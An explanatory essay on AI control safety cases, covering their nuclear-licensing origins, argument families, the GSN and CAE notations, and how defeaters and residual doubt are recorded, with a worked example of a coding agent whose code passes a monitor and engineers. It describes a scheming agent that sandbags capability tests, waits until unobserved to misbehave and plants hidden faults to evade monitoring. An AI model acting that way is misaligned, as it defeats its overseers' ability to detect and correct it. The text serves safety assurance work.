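# Argument notations and defeaters in AI control safety cases

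## What a control safety case claims

A control safety case is an argument that an AI system could not cause unacceptable harm under its developer's restrictions and oversight, even if it tried. Safety cases in general are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written them for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades. AI developers took up the idea in 2024, when they needed a way to justify decisions about models whose abilities might soon become dangerous.

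*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as having four components. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In the paper's example, a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. The scope covers the system, its safeguards, its users and the conditions under which the case holds. The third component is the evidence, and the fourth is the argument that connects it to the objectives. The argument separates a safety case from a file of test reports or a checklist of good practice, because the author has to start from the presumption that the system is unsafe and explain why the evidence suffices. The developer usually writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision.

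### From nuclear licensing to frontier AI

Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act in 1959 and revised it in 1965, introducing a licensing scheme and requiring operators to produce a safety case. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) review six British sectors in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and describe how other industries followed, often after disasters of their own. Offshore oil came under a formal requirement after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Rail regulations followed in 1994, when privatisation was fragmenting the network. The defence ministry made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996, in the second issue of its Defence Standard 00-56. Civil aviation adopted safety cases only in part. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, treats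 a safety case as a means of obtaining regulatory approval, while the airborne side of the industry certifies aircraft without one and has an extremely low accident rate.

This spread came from a shift in British regulation from prescriptive to goal-based rules. Instead of showing that it meets the regulator's technical requirements, a company must now argue that its own design achieves a goal the regulator sets. This leaves room for new technology, but it makes safety depend on the quality of an argument, and a poor argument can mislead. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, about two years after the manufacturer BAE had finished a safety case for it. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, argues that the document drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should not meet outside the combustion chamber.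 Sujan and colleagues found that industries adopted the method for its face validity, because communicating safety reasoning openly seemed better than leaving it implicit, rather than because trials had shown that it worked.

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, set out a research programme on safety cases. It reasoned that capability tests were enough to rule out the most severe risks from the models of the time, but that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Anthropic had already included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its policies for a future class of models, and Google DeepMind had listed a safety case among its deployment safeguards, to be validated by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues also argued that safety cases are flexible. Safeguards for frontier AI, the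 most capable general-purpose models, change so quickly that detailed rules may not fit the next system, whereas a safety case lets a developer use whatever methods suit the current one.

By autumn 2026, the idea of safety cases had extended to training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. Some safety engineers doubt that AI safety cases have much in common with engineering safety cases besides the name. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at deployment, whereas an engineering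 safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system retires. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step among many. OpenAI's attention to training meets part of this objection, but a document that accompanies a training run is still quite different from one that shapes the design.

### Four families of argument

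*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make into four families and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The robber might fail to steal the diamond because he is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), or because he does not steal (trustworthiness). If none of these applies, the head of a security company might vouch that the diamond is secure (deference).

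In an inability argument, the developer claims that an AI system lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm, regardless of any restrictions on it. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm under its restrictions and oversight, even if it tried. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of another AI, at least as credible as human experts, that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these types of argument in roughly this order as models grow more powerful.

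A coding agent illustrates the difference between inability and control arguments. Suppose a robotics company lets an AI agent write software for its machines and worries that the agent might plant a dangerous fault. In an inability argument, the company would claim that the agent is not skilled enough to write such a fault, however much access it had. In a control argument, the company would accept that the agent may have the skill and rely on its safeguards: the agent can only propose changes, a monitoring program screens each proposal, and an engineer must approve it before it reaches a robot. Removing all these safeguards would invalidate only the control argument.

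The control argument therefore needs premises that the inability argument does not. The company must protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from thieves, who could run the model without restrictions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds the premise that nobody will modify the system in a way that unlocks its harmful capabilities. If the monitoring program is itself an AI, someone must also show that it is reliable. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme this takes a trustworthiness argument, so a realistic control case will include an argument from another family.

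Inability arguments can also rely on control. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case much like the one above, arguing that a coding agent at the fictional Robot-Corp lacks the ability to sabotage the company's code by scheming, which means covertly pursuing objectives that conflict with its developer's intentions. One step of this inability argument is that an agent under human-designed oversight cannot cause unacceptable harm unless it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans. That step gives no reassurance without the oversight, so the case relies on control even though it isn't called a control case.

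### One claim and the doubts about it

A claim is a statement that a case's author wants the reader to accept. In the Robot-Corp example, the claim is that the agent cannot deliberately sabotage the company's code. Evidence is the material that supports a claim, such as the agent's poor results on tests of its ability to act unnoticed.

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim, an item of evidence or an argument step may fail. In the Robot-Corp case, one defeater for the stealth tests is that the agent might be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of its capabilities. A model that aimed to stay in use could do this, and its low score would then be weak evidence about its skill.

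The company can investigate this. Clymer and colleagues propose training the model on human demonstrations of the test task and then testing it again, since a model that still fails is more likely to be truly unable to do the task. They concede that researchers have a limited understanding of when such training reveals hidden abilities, and that a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. Some doubt will probably remain after the investigation. Someone with the authority to do so must assess this residual doubt and either accept it or refuse to deploy the agent.

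### An opponent, and a limit on its ability

Control arguments are unusual among safety arguments because the developer assumes that the system may act against its overseers, for example by waiting to misbehave until no one is checking. The developer supposes that the AI is pursuing its best available strategy for causing harm, whether or not anyone believes that it would. A large advantage of this deliberately pessimistic assumption is that the developer does not have to establish what the model's objectives are, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

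Long trouble-free operation is evidence that a machine part is reliable, but it is weaker evidence that an AI is safe, because a scheming model might behave well for just as long while it waits for a better opportunity. The developer therefore uses a red team, which plays the part of the AI and looks for ways to defeat the control measures. If the red team fails, the developer must still show that the team was about as good at finding such strategies as the AI would be.

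Because of that comparison, control arguments hold only up to some level of capability. Clymer and colleagues list several advantages that a red team has over the AI. It has private knowledge of the countermeasures, can try one approach after another, and can use AI assistance. They thought that these advantages might suffice for moderately capable systems, meaning those that could automate at least half of the cognitive work in a major economy, measured by economic value. They were much less confident about systems whose output humans cannot reliably evaluate. Such a system might devise plans that no red team has considered, and its ordinary work would also be hard to monitor. However, they also point out that an AI cannot spend all its computing resources on evasion, so it might do superhuman work and still plan its evasion less well than the red team does. They admit that they do not know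 how far this point extends.

The limit may come sooner for some harms. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that the comparison with a red team will become difficult to defend once a system is about as capable as human experts.

Inability arguments also have a limit, which is lower because they cannot rely on any safeguards. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) takes Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a sign that developers are approaching this limit. Anthropic made that decision because the model had become more capable in areas related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reasoning OpenAI gave in November 2026 already has the form of a control argument. OpenAI relies heavily on security and isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment,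 meaning that its models have the intended aims. It also concluded from a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that isolation alone should not be trusted to contain highly capable models.

A control argument holds only for a limited time, and the developer's own work shortens that time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that AI companies are trying to build many of the capabilities that would undermine the inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same point applies equally to control cases. The reviewers wanted the inability case to include an account of what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer build in a buffer by allowing in advance for a certain amount of improvement, and prepare a new case once the system has exceeded it.

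### Why anyone would draw the argument

Even the small case of the coding agent now depends on the security of the weights, the reliability of the monitor, the skill of the red team and a forecast of how fast the agent will improve. A reader can easily miss that one of these has no support when the case is written as a long report. An unsupported claim is easier to see in a diagram, where each claim has its own box and lines connect it to whatever supports it.

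*Safety Cases*, a 2020 critique of research on the subject by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the idea to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard developed two diagram languages. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal logic and on the graphical models then spreading through software engineering. Goal Structuring Notation breaks goals down until items of evidence support them, while Claims-Arguments-Evidence puts an explicit argument step between each claim and its support.

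Much of the benefit may come from writing the argument out. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that documenting a safety case exposes implicit assumptions and makes the evidence easier to question. AISI also thought the notations useful in a young field because they can represent arguments that are incomplete or only partly structured. But it was unsure how much structure is appropriate for AI, and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the format.

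Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence were developed for reactors, trains and aircraft, which can fail in complicated ways but do not fail deliberately. Even in those fields, Habli and colleagues judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. A control safety case concerns an opponent that adapts to its restraints and grows more capable. It is unclear whether diagrams with defeaters recorded on them help people find the weak points in such an argument or mainly make a weak argument look orderly.

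## How Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence write down an argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) produce similar diagrams, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. They differ mainly in how they treat the reasoning in between, which authors using GSN can often leave unstated.

### The elements of GSN

GSN grew out of a University of York project called A Safety Argument Manager II. Users from industry and universities began to standardise it in 2007 and published a first version in 2011. The current reference is the third version, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a volunteer working group maintains. The standard defines six elements and a mark for unfinished elements.

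| Element | Drawn as | What the author writes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition, or a reference to background information |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
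| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond beneath | A claim that the author has deliberately left without support |

Two kinds of link join these elements. SupportedBy, an arrow with a solid head, runs from a goal to the strategy, goals or solutions that support it, or from a strategy to the goals it introduces. InContextOf, an arrow with a hollow head, connects a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. Loops are not allowed, because a claim in a loop would support itself.

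The standard's running example is an industrial press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant, and three context elements refer to the design of the press, its operation and the plant. One strategy is to address every identified operating hazard, and another is to show compliance with the relevant regulations. Under the first strategy, each hazard, such as the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands, has its own goal. A goal further down concerns a safety cage around the motor and belts, and that branch ends with an inspection report as evidence. The top goal doesn't define "acceptably safe" because the argument beneath it serves as the definition.

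An author who draws arrows from one goal to two others asserts that those two are enough to establish the first. The arrows together count as a single inference. A strategy only describes this inference, so the author may omit it, although according to the standard's guidance there is always a strategy behind the step, even if it isn't written down. Omitting it makes it easier to take what the guidance calls a leap of faith. If the press case linked its top goal directly to the safety cage, readers would have to guess why a cage makes the whole press safe. The opposite mistake is to put a claim inside a strategy, where nothing underneath can support it.

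An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that element. If a control case assumes at the top that nobody has stolen the model's weights, that assumption would therefore cover every claim below. Authors sometimes use context elements for evidence or assumptions, which the guidance treats as errors. Graydon, in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, found that definitions of context allowed several interpretations, and warned that readers who interpret it differently may place their confidence in the wrong things.

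An author can defend a particular link by adding an assurance claim point, a small solid square on the arrow that refers to a separate argument for trusting that link. Assurance claim points, which belong to an optional extension, are the closest GSN comes to a side-warrant, a statement of why an argument step is justified.

### Recording a challenge in GSN

The third version of the Goal Structuring Notation standard added a dialectic extension, which lets people argue against a case inside its own diagram. In *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), the Safety-Critical Systems Club connected this addition to criticisms of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the Nimrod accident.

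The extension adds one link and one mark. The link, Challenges, is a dashed arrow from a goal or a solution to any element or link in the diagram. A challenging goal states a counter-claim, and the challenge is complete only when an argument and evidence support that goal. A challenging solution refers directly to counter-evidence. The mark is a cross over an element or link, showing that it is defeated.

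The challenger has to attach the challenge to the part of the argument that is in doubt. If a test report is accurate but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong, the challenge belongs on the link between them, not on the report. When several goals jointly support another, there is no single link to challenge. The challenger must first insert a strategy describing the step that the original author left undescribed, and then challenge that strategy.

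A challenge can itself be challenged. In one of the standard's illustrations, counter-evidence defeats a goal, a further argument defeats the counter-evidence, and the goal loses its cross. When a cross should first appear is less clear. In the illustration, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, but the guidance also allows a process in which people decide later whether the challenge succeeds. Readers therefore need to know which process a company follows to understand what a goal without a cross means.

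Experts judge how a defeat affects the goals higher up. In another illustration, a goal loses one of its three supporting goals and remains valid, though with weaker support. This is reasonable if the three are separate reasons for believing the same thing, but wrong if the top goal needs all three. The distinction matters for control because a GSN author can use the same arrows for three safeguards that can each stop a harmful action alone and for three stages that must all work.

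The standard also uses its two words for defeaters, "rebuttal" and "undercutting", inconsistently. In the guidance for reviewers, rebuttal means producing evidence for the opposite conclusion, and undercutting means attacking the reasoning. For example, learning that a road is private undercuts the inference that a driver doing 80 miles an hour on it is breaking the speed limit. In the guidance on dialectics, rebuttal means making a challenge with a supported argument, and undercutting means making one with additional facts. According to a footnote, the next version will resolve this conflict. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing GSN cases automatically, uses the meanings from the guidance on dialectics.

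### The elements of CAE and its five steps

The basic elements of CAE are claims, evidence and arguments. A claim must be a statement that can be true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives the example "Unit testing is complete". An argument is a node between a claim and its evidence or subclaims, and contains the rule connecting them. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also describes general-purpose "other" nodes for context, and side-claims, also called side-warrants.

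CAE's argument node looks like GSN's strategy drawn in a different shape, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) treat the two terms as equivalents in *Assurance 2.0*. CAE differs from GSN in permitting only five kinds of step, called blocks, each of which needs a different kind of side-warrant. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived the blocks from an analysis of real cases in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*.

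Decomposition divides a claim into subclaims. The side-warrant must show that the list of parts is complete and that what holds for each part holds for the whole. A company that argues an agent is safe because each of its five tools is safe has to show that there is no sixth tool and that the five remain safe when the agent combines them. A side-warrant can also concern timing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a decomposition into three activities, and its side-warrant is that the activities follow one another without delay.

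A substitution replaces a claim about one object or property with a claim about another said to be equivalent. *Justifying the Dependability and Security of Business-Critical Blockchain-based Applications* (2021) gives the example of replacing a real system with a simulation of it. The side-warrant must establish that the two are equivalent in every respect that matters to the claim. Much of the evidence about AI needs this step, because researchers can measure how a model behaves in a test but want to know how it will behave in use. If the side-warrant refers to a theory outside the case, the step is only as good as that theory.

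Concretion makes a vague claim precise by adding a definition or a number. For example, "harmful code is caught" might become "the safeguards stop at least 99 in 100 harmful changes". The side-warrant must show that the precise claim captures what the vague one meant, including that missing up to one harmful change in a hundred is tolerable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar step, which replaces "the system has this property" with "the system meets these requirements". Justifying that step requires showing that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

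Calculation covers values that the author computes or proves. The side-warrant must show that the method is right for the problem and that its conditions hold. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful changes and engineers who read every change miss 20%. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of the two, 2%. If the engineers miss everything that the monitor misses, the joint rate is 10%. Multiplying the rates doesn't test whether the misses are independent, so the side-warrant must show that they are.

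Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence beneath it. The side-warrant must show that the evidence is trustworthy and that it bears on this claim. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that asking for evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive", so the author has to stop at some point. Bloomfield and Rushby add the stricter test that the evidence must discriminate between the claim and its negation. One measure they describe, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, takes the probabilities of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and divides their difference by their sum.

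Suppose a good monitor would pass a certain test with probability 0.9. If the test uses obvious faults, a poor monitor might pass with probability 0.6, and the measure is (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.2. If the faults are subtle and a poor monitor would pass with probability only 0.1, the measure rises to 0.8. Passing the test with obvious faults is therefore only weak evidence that the monitor is good. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers on such judgements, and think that ratings of low, medium and high already bring much of the benefit.

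### One control claim in both notations

The robotics company, for example, wants to claim that harmful code from its coding agent is caught before use. It relies on a monitoring program and on engineers who decide what to do with code the monitor flags. Its evidence is an audit of the agent's permissions and a trial in which staff planted faults in code and recorded what the monitor and the engineers did. One reviewer doubts that the planted faults were realistic.

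In GSN, with the dialectic extension, the argument could look like this:

- Goal 1: Harmful code from the agent is caught before use.
  - Context 1: Company definition of "harmful code"
  - Strategy 1: Argument over the stages of handling the agent's code
    - Goal 2: All code from the agent goes through the monitor.
      - Solution 1: Audit of the agent's permissions
    - Goal 3: The monitor flags all harmful code.
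      - Solution 2: Monitor results from the planted-fault trial
      - Challenge to the link between Goal 3 and Solution 2
        - Goal 5 (undeveloped): The planted faults were easier to detect than faults the agent would write.
    - Goal 4: Engineers block all harmful code that the monitor flags.
      - Solution 3: Engineers' decisions from the planted-fault trial

In CAE, with side-warrants and a defeater, the same argument becomes:

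- Claim 1: Harmful code from the agent is caught before use.
  - Argument 1 (decomposition by stage)
    - Side-warrant 1: No code runs until the engineers have decided on it, and nobody alters it afterwards.
    - Claim 2: All code from the agent goes through the monitor.
      - Argument 2 (evidence incorporation)
        - Side-warrant 2: The audit covered every route by which the agent can submit code.
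        - Evidence 1: Audit of the agent's permissions
    - Claim 3: The monitor flags all harmful code.
      - Argument 3 (evidence incorporation)
        - Side-warrant 3: The planted faults were as hard to detect as any the agent would write.
          - Defeater 1: The planted faults were easier to detect than faults the agent would write.
        - Evidence 2: Monitor results from the planted-fault trial
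    - Claim 4: Engineers block all harmful code that the monitor flags.
      - Argument 4 (evidence incorporation)
        - Side-warrant 4: Engineers review code as carefully in daily work as they did in the trial.
        - Evidence 3: Engineers' decisions from the planted-fault trial

The GSN version is shorter because it leaves out four statements on which the conclusion depends. The most serious omission is the first side-warrant. Without this warrant, code could run while an engineer was still reading it, and harmful code could come into use even if all three subclaims were true. A GSN author can add the side-warrant as an assumption or as a fourth supporting goal, but the rules do not require it. They do not require the strategy or the context either.

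The two notations differ more at the bottom of the diagram, where evidence supports claims. The GSN rules allow a strategy between two goals but not between a goal and a solution. An author who wants to explain why the trial supports the claim about the monitor must therefore use something else, such as an intermediate goal, a justification or an assurance claim point. In CAE, the step from evidence to claim has its own argument node, and the side-warrant goes beside it.

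This difference affects how easily a reader finds the doubt about the planted faults. The CAE version already contains the sentence that the defeater contradicts, so a reader could have questioned it before anyone recorded a defeater. The GSN version doesn't mention how planted faults compare with real ones until the challenge, so a reader would see only a trial and a claim if the reviewer had not thought of it. The reviewer's doubt also shows the confusion over terms. It undercuts in the standard's first sense, because it attacks the reasoning, but it would be a rebuttal in the second sense once somebody had supported it.

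GSN has the advantage of separate shapes for context, assumptions and justifications, so readers can see whether a statement is a definition, something the author takes for granted or a reason. CAE has only its general-purpose node for context, and the example above omits the definition of "harmful code" without breaking any rule. GSN also has a published convention for drawing challenges and their defeat. Bloomfield and colleagues added defeaters to CAE as an extension and, in 2021, still described the best way to draw the defeat of a defeater as a research topic.

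People who write CAE arguments can leave out side-warrants too. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from their templates for brevity, but say that a real application would need to state and justify them. Without its side-warrants, the CAE version has the same gaps as the GSN one, although an informed reader could still tell what to ask for from the labels "decomposition" and "evidence incorporation".

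Both versions also let the author overclaim. The GSN guidance cautions against words such as "all" and "every". No finite trial can establish that a monitor flags all harmful code. A concretion step would replace "all" with a rate that the trial could support, and the company would then have to say what rate it considers good enough.

### Legal diagrams and valid arguments

A diagram can satisfy every rule of its notation and still contain a bad argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true, and that an arrow records only what the author asserts. In its review procedure, reviewers first make sure they understand the argument and check its form for faults such as loops, unsupported claims and stray evidence. Software can do some of this checking. Reviewers then ask whether the author has explained enough for anyone to judge the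 argument, and after that whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion.

For that last question, the guidance lists properties that drawing rules can't guarantee, such as coverage, relevance and the independence of items of evidence. In the coding example, two of the three subclaims rest on the same trial. If the planted faults were unrealistic, the evidence about the engineers may be as weak as the evidence about the monitor, but the diagrams still show them as two separate items.

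Researchers have tried to give the notations a stricter meaning. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), earlier formal interpretations typically address whether claims are true, not how much confidence their justification deserves. The paper instead assigns degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty to the elements of an argument and computes how they combine. Such a method can calculate how a judgement about the planted faults affects confidence in the top claim, but somebody still has to make that judgement.

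The two traditions also differ on how strict a step should be. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step in the finished case to be deductive, so that the subclaims and the side-warrant together guarantee the claim above. They argue that doubts then "have nowhere to hide". While a case is in progress, they suggest marking an incomplete step with the side-warrant "something missing here". The GSN guidance treats safety arguments as generally inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable, and advises reviewers not to chase "an unattainable deductive argument".

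The author of a control case can always make a step deductive by strengthening its side-warrant. The top step of the coding example is already deductive, because if the three subclaims and the first side-warrant are true, harmful code cannot come into use. The uncertainty has moved into the statements below. One of these is that the planted faults were as hard to detect as any the agent would write. The company cannot confirm this from the faults alone, because it would also need to know how well the agent can hide a fault when it tries.

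## How defeaters and remaining doubt are recorded and weighed

The reviewer's doubt about the planted faults can be shown on both diagrams, but someone still has to decide how serious it is and what would settle it. Safety engineers borrowed much of their approach to such doubts from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief.

### From epistemology to safety engineering

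Someone who hears that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, but will withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In 1987 the philosopher John Pollock set out the notion of a defeater, a reason to withdraw such a conclusion, and distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the grounds do not support it, though it may still be true. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) credits Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein with adding a third kind, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to distrust the evidence itself.

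In the coding-agent case, the company claims that its engineers block all harmful code that the monitor flags, and cites their decisions in the planted-fault trial as evidence. If an engineer once approved a flagged change that later proved harmful, the record of that approval is a rebutting defeater. If the person who scored the trial mislabelled some of the planted faults, that is an undermining defeater. If the scores are correct but the engineers knew a trial was under way, that is an undercutting defeater, because they may review code less carefully outside a trial.

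The three discoveries call for different repairs: the company would have to change its claim or its safeguards after the first, rescore the trial after the second, and run an unannounced trial after the third. Usage of the terms is inconsistent, and not only in the GSN standard. In their 2020 manifesto for Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby recognised only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and counted too little testing as undercutting. Stating clearly which claim, item of evidence or argument step is in doubt matters more than the label.

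Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein built a method, eliminative argumentation, around defeaters. It draws on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. The author tries to refute the reasons a system might be unsafe, one at a time, rather than confirm that it is safe. The diagram, called a confidence map, includes the defeaters, and readers may accept a claim only when the author has eliminated all of them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the marks that end a line of questioning. The author uses one of them, "Is OK", to assert that the premises of an inference are equivalent to its conclusion, so no undercutting defeater is possible. According to *CoDefeater* (2024), people still typically draw defeaters in this notation, although GSN and CAE can now accommodate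 them.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that an author can inflate the number of eliminated defeaters, which some engineers treat as a measure of diligence, by adding trivial variations on one doubt. They compare defeaters to the hazards of a physical system, where reviewers judge a hazard analysis by its method and the care taken over it rather than by the number of hazards found. Eliminating every listed reason why a system might be unsafe also does not show that the system is safe unless the list is complete. Any case that argues hazard by hazard has the same weakness, since its author can say only that nobody knows of a circumstance in which the system is unsafe.

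### The procedure in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 keeps the positive argument and uses defeaters to test it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) approaches confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, dialectical examination (argument for and against) and residual risk.

The team first builds the positive case from the five kinds of CAE step, adding side-warrants until each reasoning step is as deductive as possible. It brings in evidence in two stages. The first claim reports only a measurement, for example that the monitor flagged 96 of 100 planted faults. A further step, usually a substitution, leads to a claim useful to the argument, such as that the monitor would flag at least nine in ten faults written by the agent.

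It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from evidence. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. Armouring the fuselage because it had more holes would have been a mistake. The figures came only from aircraft that had survived, so they showed where an aircraft could be hit and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armour where there were no holes. A company's log of the harmful changes its monitor has caught similarly omits those the monitor missed.

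Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a team can build a positive case for every system. When a system already exists, its assessors must either discover reasons to trust it or place it in an architecture "where it needs little or no trust". Bloomfield and Rushby think discovering such reasons may be infeasible for AI systems, which lack the designed structure that would supply them. This favours control arguments, which rest mainly on permissions, monitors and reviews that people designed.

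The search for defeaters comes next and is meant to counter the author's tendency to see only support for the case. Anyone can record a vague worry as a doubt, which investigation should then turn into a specific defeater attached to a specific part of the argument. Since there are only five kinds of step, a team can list the usual defeaters for each kind and check for them in turn. For example, a decomposition may leave out a part, and a substitution may overlook a relevant difference. A separate team can also write a counter-case, which in Bloomfield and Rushby's version argues that the top claim is false. The counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed, whereas the main case has to answer them all. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that some challengers come from outside the AI company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

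In Assurance 2.0, a claim loses its support as soon as somebody attaches a defeater to it, and so does every claim above that depends on it. GSN leaves this point to each company's process. The team then investigates, with several possible results:

- If the defeater is a false alarm, the team refutes it with a counter-argument or counter-evidence, and the claim regains its support.
- If the defeater is correct, the team changes the argument, the system or both.
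- If the defeater is correct but the risk is small enough, the team may accept it as a residual doubt.

A correct defeater can leave a claim unsupported without making it false. If the planted faults were too easy, the company has no good evidence about the monitor, but the monitor may still be good. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore mark claims as true, false or unsupported, and they mark the claim about the monitor as unsupported. They also keep refuted defeaters on file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for each dismissal.

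The aim is indefeasible confidence. A justification is indefeasible when the team has considered all reasonable doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Known doubts may remain, as long as someone has examined each one and consciously accepted it. An assessor then writes what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, which gives a judgement on the system and identifies, among other things, the evidence that could disprove it.

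Bloomfield and Rushby treat indefeasibility as the signal to stop work on a case, but it is hard to recognise because it concerns doubts that nobody has yet raised. A team that has run out of ideas looks much like one that has found every defeater. In interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), practitioners identified one barrier as not knowing whether to trust an assessment of confidence, including when to stop looking for defeaters.

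### Doubts that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into three categories by source. A deductiveness doubt is a suspicion that a reasoning step has left something out. For example, engineers may design a system to withstand two faults because experience suggests this is enough, but a third fault could still occur. An evidential doubt concerns a type of evidence that is slightly unreliable throughout the case, such as human judgements about which software warnings are false alarms. An interior doubt concerns a logically valid step that may not apply in this setting, because its justification is unconvincing. If the team suspects that the step is wrong, it has to resolve the doubt rather than accept it as residual.

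The probability that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities of the three kinds of doubt. This limit holds only if the team has identified every residual doubt, so its reliability depends on how thoroughly the team searched for them.

The team also rates each doubt by its risk, which is its likelihood multiplied by the harm that would follow. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold of concern on its own, and the team must remove or reduce it. A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it, so ten could be acceptable when a hundred would not be. A negligible doubt stays below the threshold no matter how often it recurs. A finished case may contain negligible doubts, and it may contain minor doubts if the team has shown that their combined risk is manageable.

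These ratings require care in a control case. Recording a third sensor's possible failure as a minor doubt does not change how likely it is, and an agent looking for a weakness may find and use one that would rarely matter by chance. The company therefore needs to ask how bad the consequences would be if the agent knew of the weakness.

### Weighing one item of evidence

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is one of several confirmation measures, which express how strongly evidence supports a claim. I. J. Good and Alan Turing compared the same two probabilities in wartime codebreaking, and Good's measure is the logarithm of their ratio:

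log [ P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | not claim) ]

Taking the logarithm gives irrelevant evidence a score of zero. The ratio itself is easier to use for updating a belief, because multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by the ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

For the monitor test with obvious faults, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the company began with even odds that its monitor was good, a pass moves the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability. With subtle faults, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a pass moves even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%.

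The final probability alone is a poor guide to how much the test contributed. A company that was already 90% sure of its monitor would be about 93% sure after passing the test with obvious faults, so almost all of its confidence came from before the test. Measures associated with Keynes and Eells therefore compare belief in the claim before and after the evidence, as a ratio or a difference. Bloomfield and Rushby see value in trying several measures because each makes the assessor answer a different question. Good's measure, for example, requires the assessor to think about what would happen if the claim were false.

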